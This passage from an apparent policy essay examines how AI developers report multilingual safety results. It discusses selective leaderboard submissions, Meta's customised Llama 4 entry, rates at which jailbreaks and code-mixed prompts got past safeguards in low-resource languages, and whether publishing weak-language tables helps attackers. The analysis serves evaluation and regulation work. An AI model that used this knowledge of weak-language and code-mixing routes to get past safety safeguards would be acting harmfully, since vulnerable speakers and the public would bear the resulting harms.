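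Choosing the best of several scores raises the reported score even if every version is equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made these models and competes in the ranking.

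LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators say any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that they published their policy in March 2024. They point out that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped. They also reject a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points, because the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. The operators estimate that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

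The overlapping margins don't resolve the main criticism. Two identical models can get different scores by luck, and a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck. The operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases, which Willison, a software developer and blogger, found disappointing. But the developer can look at the scores before deciding which model to release. The point about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after the developer has chosen don't have that bias. It is unclear how much the practice distorted the ranking, but 11 points is more plausible than 100.

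Meta did more than choose among versions. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to win votes. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

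The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its practices. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has labelled the scores of models tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It also lists retired models publicly. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish the scores of unreleased versions, but the changelog's updates from September 2025 until October 2026 mention no plan to do so. Testing before release is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

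When a safety test has a fixed number of prompts, no new votes come in later to correct a lucky score. Suppose a model's true unsafe response rate in Telugu is 5%. If its developer ran ten tests, each with 300 new prompts, and published the lowest result, the published rate would be about 3% on average. A law could allow unlimited private testing but require developers to test the version on sale with new prompts and file the result, whatever it is. This would require one more test per language. It seems better than making developers publish every internal run, which would give them a reason to test less.

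### Averaging weak languages with strong ones

An average across languages can hide poor safety in one of them. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7 of 100 in Somali. If it also refused every harmful prompt in eight other languages, its average refusal rate across the ten would be 90.7%.

Leading models have smaller gaps, but averages hide those too. On average, 5.9% of the attacks in *XL-SafetyBench* succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 21.1% for the Arabic prompts about the United Arab Emirates and averaged 4.2% across the other nine countries. Comparing English with an average of all languages also understates the gap, because the average includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall on *AIR-BENCH Live*, so it averaged 0.49 in the other three languages.

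Separate rows for each language would prevent this, much as accounting rules stopped companies from combining the results of different lines of business, but each row needs its own full sample. Readers may also focus on the worst row, which can be the worst by chance. If a model had a true failure rate of 5% in all 40 languages and the developer tested each with 300 prompts, the worst language would typically show about 8%. Publishing margins of error would help, as would retesting the worst language before drawing conclusions from its result.

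### Telling gaming from honest error

Most of these problems can arise without bad intent, so you can't tell from a wrong figure alone whether the developer meant to mislead. For example, a judge model may pass unsafe answers in Thai because nobody checked its grading in that language.

The direction of the errors is a clue to whether they were deliberate. If a regulator rechecked ten languages and honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the developer, all ten would favour it only about once in a thousand times. But errors often share a cause. The judge in the Japanese tests missed unsafe answers but never marked a safe one as unsafe, so a developer that used a similar judge for every language could get ten errors in its favour without cheating.

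Requiring developers to declare their method before they test would give a regulator firmer evidence. They would specify the prompts, judge, model version, number of runs and how they will treat failed or unclear answers. Departing from that method without disclosing it would be a violation, even if nobody could prove intent. Developers could still make changes that they disclosed and had a good reason for, such as replacing a judge that turned out to be useless in Telugu.

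Missing answers need a separate rule because they can make a model look safer than it is, just as missing demographic entries obscured lenders' records. *XL-SafetyBench* left out 100 of CroissantLLM's 450 answers, nearly all because the prompts were too long for the model. When it counted every excluded answer from the local models as a successful attack, the correlation changed only from −0.81 to −0.79, but CroissantLLM's attack success rate would rise from 8% to about 28%. If developers had to publish this worst case beside the main figure, they would gain nothing by dropping answers that hurt their scores, and those with an innocent reason for missing answers could explain it. Even with all these rules, a developer could still avoid a bad score by withdrawing support for the language.

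## Languages with little data and few testers

Developers lose the least by dropping languages with few paying customers, and models often do worst in those languages. Speakers of Hausa or Kamba might therefore gain nothing from a reporting rule that improved safety in Korean or Hindi. Their languages are also the hardest to test, because there is little text to build a test from and few people to grade the answers.

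### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, Migone excluded the requests it had answered unsafely in English, then measured how often it answered the rest unsafely in translation. The average rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 requests in English and to 300 of the same requests in Hausa, with 80 requests getting unsafe answers in both languages. Its unsafe response rate in Hausa is 30%. Migone's method excludes the 100 requests that got unsafe answers in English. Of the remaining 900, 220 get unsafe answers in Hausa, so the rate falls to about 24%.

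This method measures how much safety a model loses in translation, but it can't detect a gain, because it discards the requests on which the model might do better in Hausa. Zhang and colleagues found 22 configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, and Migone's measure would miss that. It can also show a loss where there is none. If a model gave unsafe answers to a random 10% of requests in each language, it would score 10% even though Hausa speakers were no worse off. A reporting rule should require the plain rate of unsafe answers in every language, because a harmful answer in Hausa does the same damage whether or not an English speaker would have received one too.

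Chance could produce rates of 22% to 44% only if the models were about as unsafe in English, which seems unlikely. For hate and discrimination, Welo Data (2026) reports that less than 10% of answers were unsafe in English, compared with 40% to 50% in several low-resource languages. Migone leads research at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data, so it stands to gain if developers worry about such gaps.

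The failures clustered in broadly the same language families for all ten models. According to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, the largest increases were in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Zulu, Yoruba and Swahili, and in Nilo-Saharan, another group of African languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) attributes the pattern to how much data models have for each family, and finds no meaningful effect of word order.

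Bad translation may explain part of this. Migone could not separate how unsafe the models were in a language family from how bad the translations were for that family. But the models differed in which families they handled worst, and those differences remained under every control Migone applied. The test is therefore better evidence that models have different weak spots than that any particular family is the most dangerous.

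Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the rates in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same answers. Small choices can matter, such as whether a tester who asks each English question several times excludes a question for a single unsafe answer. If developers could choose the formula, most could pick one that improved their model's position.

Results for a single model can vary even more between tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the same model refused only 7 of 100 harmful requests in Somali. Some of the difference is probably because one test counted unsafe answers and the other counted refusals. The 35 unsafe answers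 also included only five to eight per language, and a program labelled them without any check by native speakers. Even if every label was right, seven unsafe answers out of 75 would fit a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

### Research on African languages

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 50 papers selected from about 1,500. It finds far fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. One of the few is *LSR* (March 2026), which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. *LSR* reports that nobody had previously published a systematic evaluation of safety in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo.

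Lemofouet and colleagues describe one study in which an open OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English probably wouldn't mention those products, so a model could score well in Hausa and still give this advice. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) offers broader evidence from 59 languages. Harmful requests with local details succeeded about as often as generic versions, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours appeared with both. A single translated test could therefore give roughly the right overall success rate but miss many of the specific dangers.

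More tests in African languages appeared within months of *LSR*. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal and locally adapted prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of prompts in English and 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101, an open model from Cohere's research lab, gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but according to the study, such a result means little until someone checks whether the model understood the prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was within 7 points of its English rate in Yoruba and within 1 point in Pidgin, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

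Researchers are filling some of the gap without a reporting rule, but they mostly test small or superseded models, and usually only once. A rule would add regular results for the models people are using now.

The review covers only papers in English from major databases, so it could miss work that African researchers published locally or in French. Lemofouet and colleagues also used a language model to screen papers, though they say they checked the ones it rejected.

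### Whose language goes on the list

The easiest rule to write into law would require results for each official language, and the EU already uses its official languages as the basis for platforms' moderation reports. In Nigeria, where the official language is English, the same rule would leave out Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, which each have tens of millions of speakers, as well as Nigerian Pidgin.

Requiring results only for languages above a minimum number of speakers would cover widely spoken languages with little data but leave out those of small communities. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests in Scots Gaelic, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers. Almost none of the people who might exploit such a weakness would speak Gaelic.

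Counting a model's users instead of a language's speakers leaves out people the model already serves badly. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, which limits how well AI can serve billions of people. People who get poor answers in Twi may switch to English or give up, and either way the developer's records will show little demand for Twi.

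If the law relied on each developer's list of supported languages, the developer would decide who was left out. Peppin and colleagues suggest looking at how much dedicated work a developer has put into each language during training and testing. This would make the list more informative but still leave out the languages that developers have neglected.

If developers had to publish results for all 7,000 or so languages, no language would be formally excluded, but nearly every entry would read "not tested", and the few that mattered would be hard to find. Many languages also have no standard written form in which to test a chatbot.

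The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers for tests on weapons and cyberattacks:

- Priority languages would get the full set of tests. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
- Additional languages would get a basic set.
- Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and targeted research funding.

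The Forum wants broader language coverage in adversarial tests, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers can use languages that few ordinary customers use. An attacker also needs only one language in which the safeguards are weak, and adding other widely spoken languages to the test might not reveal it.

One of the Forum's criteria for the top tier, available resources, puts the languages in this section at a disadvantage. If developers apply it, a language with plenty of data gets the fullest tests, while Hausa may get only the minimum despite its many speakers. For everyday harms, a law could put every language above a certain number of speakers in the top tier, even if good tests don't exist yet, and use a broad, cheaper screen to look for weaknesses in languages with fewer speakers.

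### The cost of 100 languages

Suppose the law required 1,000 harmful prompts in each of 100 languages, and two people spent five minutes each grading every answer. The total is

100 × 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 1,000,000 minutes,

or about 16,700 hours per model. At $50 an hour, grading would cost about $830,000. An equal number of harmless prompts would double that. Writing the 100,000 harmful prompts at 20 minutes each would take another 33,000 hours and cost about $1.7 million, but all developers could use the same set.

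The largest developers can afford this, since training a leading model already cost over $100 million in 2024. A university that releases a free model could not. This is one reason to limit the rule to the most powerful models, as Kanepajs and colleagues propose.

Almost all of the cost of testing is people's time. Al Sahili and colleagues projected that machine-translating seven test sets into 11 languages would cost between $97 and $145. A developer that skipped the human graders could report results for 100 languages for very little money, but nobody would know whether the results were right.

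Finding graders is harder than paying them. One model needs about 167 hours of grading per language, roughly a month's work for one person. If five developers each released four models a year, each language would need about 3,300 hours of grading, or two full-time jobs. Plenty of people are qualified to do this in Hindi, but for Kamba an employer would have to find people who read the language well, can recognise dangerous advice, are willing to read such advice all day and don't already work for a developer.

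Peppin and colleagues describe how easily such work can be disrupted. Cohere's research lab recruited volunteers around the world for Aya, a project to build models and data for 101 languages. The Burmese team began with 35 motivated volunteers, but civil war in Myanmar forced them to withdraw. The coordinator for Armenian left because of another conflict, and power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early. A legal deadline would not have prevented these disruptions.

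Automated judges can't yet make up for the shortage of human testers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one safety filter is said to cover 17 languages and another 119, but that the training data for such filters relies heavily on machine translations from English. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested models on prompts in African languages and on English translations of them. It singles out Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, a model adapted to African languages, for recognising categories of unsafe content almost equally well in both. It scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages, on a scale that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The small difference is encouraging, but a judge with scores like these would be wrong too often to grade results for a public table.

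Governments could reduce everyone's work by paying for shared tests. Peppin and colleagues recommend funding open test sets and long-term annotation in endangered languages. A shared team of graders could also grade each developer's answers in turn, which would give them steadier employment than separate contracts. For languages with very few graders, a sample of 300 prompts would take 50 hours per model and still reveal a large gap.

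### When a developer drops a language

If a developer drops Hausa from its list of supported languages only to avoid publishing a score, Hausa speakers get the same model with less information about it. To prevent this, the law could set its own list of languages and require results for each one in which the model passes a simple comprehension test, even if the developer doesn't claim to support it.

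Blocking the language altogether would do more harm. A farmer who asks about a pesticide in Hausa would get no answer instead of one with, say, a one in ten chance of being unsafe, and might have nowhere better to ask. Blocking would at least stop attackers from using the language, which may matter more for a model that can help with weapons.

How often developers would block a language depends on the consequences of a bad result. If a rule only required publication, few would have reason to, because reporting "not tested" would usually be easier. A compulsory warning or a maximum unsafe response rate would give them more reason, especially for languages that bring in little revenue. A regulator could require developers to give several months' notice before blocking a language and to publish its last test results, so that speakers would know whether safety was the real reason.

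A developer that keeps supporting the language may still choose an easy fix that makes the model worse. Kanepajs and colleagues report that instructing a model to "think in English", or training it on text it generated in a low-resource language, can make it less useful outside English. The model would answer fewer harmful requests, but it might also answer fewer harmless ones, such as a farmer's question.

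### Effort moves to the languages that count

A developer could neglect languages it doesn't have to report on, as hospitals could when they had to publish only some of their safety results. If the law lists 40 languages, the developer's safety team has a strong incentive to move people from unlisted languages to listed ones.

Safety work in one language can also help others. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a safety filter that was trained in nine languages and also worked in others, and a study in which safety training in a carefully chosen subset of languages carried over to many more. However, they also describe research in which training a model on harmless text in a new language weakened its existing safeguards. Whether models become safer or less safe in languages left out of the published results probably depends on the training method, and readers couldn't tell from those results which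 had happened.

A lottery would give developers a reason to care about the unlisted languages. Suppose a regulator drew ten of 300 such languages each year, after developers had released their models. Grading 1,000 answers twice in each of the ten would take about 1,700 hours per model. If a model were badly unsafe in 30% of the 300 languages, the draw would have only about a 3% chance of missing all the unsafe ones. The regulator could also draw from each large language family in turn, since Migone found that failures cluster by family.

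But any given language would come up only once in 30 years on average. The public would learn from the lottery how a model does in neglected languages generally, but most Kamba speakers would learn nothing about Kamba. The lottery would complement the random rechecks of developers' figures that the Gujarat experiment suggests, because the regulator would produce results where none existed.

### Telling attackers where a model is weak

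A table of unsafe response rates would show an attacker which language to try first. It would probably not help the attacker much with everyday harms such as fraud, because the test that Kanepajs and colleagues ran was cheap enough for an attacker to copy, and researchers have already published which languages and language families tend to have weak safeguards.

Weapons are different because a developer can watch for dangerous requests and close the accounts that send them, so someone who has to try forty languages runs more risk of being caught than someone who can go straight to the one with the weakest safeguards. Leaving weapons out of the public table would help only partly, because a model that readily assists with fraud in Yoruba is probably easier to misuse for other purposes in that language.

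Developers could file the most sensitive results confidentially and publish the rest after perhaps 90 days, to give them time to fix the worst weaknesses. Researchers commonly give software companies a similar period before announcing a security flaw. Better safety training in Hausa might take longer, but a developer could meanwhile translate each request into English and screen the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that this approach detects toxic text better than multilingual filters do in most low-resource languages.

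If a weakness remained after 90 days, the regulator would have to choose between warning users and withholding the information from attackers. For everyday harms, it should normally publish at least a broad band, such as "over 20%". That would give a Hausa speaker or a hospital reason to be cautious, while an attacker would learn little that a day of testing wouldn't reveal. If the result stayed secret permanently, buyers and journalists couldn't press the developer to fix the weakness. That would be left to the regulator, which may have no Hausa speakers on staff.

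### Dialects, mixed speech and control of the data

Even when a language is well tested, the tests may not cover the way people actually write it. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters and mix in English. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that switching between languages is also normal in African settings. They cite a study in which prompts that mixed languages got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 up to 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 up to 40%. Both models are old and the prompts were attacks, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversation today. But they suggest that a model could do well in formal Hindi and formal English and worse when someone combines them.

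The same problem occurs in Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English. In the study of Yoruba and Pidgin, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English. A regulator that treated Pidgin as a kind of English would miss this difference.

Scoring Hindi separately in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English would take about 500 hours of grading per model instead of 167. Doing this for every language would take up graders who could be testing other languages. A regulator could require full results for the most common written form and a sample of 300 prompts for other widely used forms. It could also require developers to state the form beside each score, so that readers know which one was tested.

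These tests are also valuable to developers as training data, because a set of Hausa prompts with graded answers can train a model as well as test one. Peppin and colleagues favour open test sets, which let researchers and small developers check a model without paying. But once a set is public, the people who wrote it lose control over how others use it.

For the official test, a regulator could pay a university or language organisation to keep the prompts, run them on each model and release only the scores and a few examples. The organisation could then decide whether to license its graded answers for training, and at what price. This would give speakers some bargaining power, since a developer with a bad Hausa score may need those answers. The organisation might also refuse, and the model would then improve more slowly.

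Lemofouet and colleagues want African language communities to help define safety standards as well as supply data. Someone would have to choose who represents each community. Hausa speakers, for example, live in several countries and disagree about politics and religion, and a government that spoke for them could classify criticism of itself as harmful. A regulator could keep a common set of questions on matters such as fraud, violence and self-harm, let local groups add their own, and publish the two sets of results separately, naming the groups that wrote the additions.
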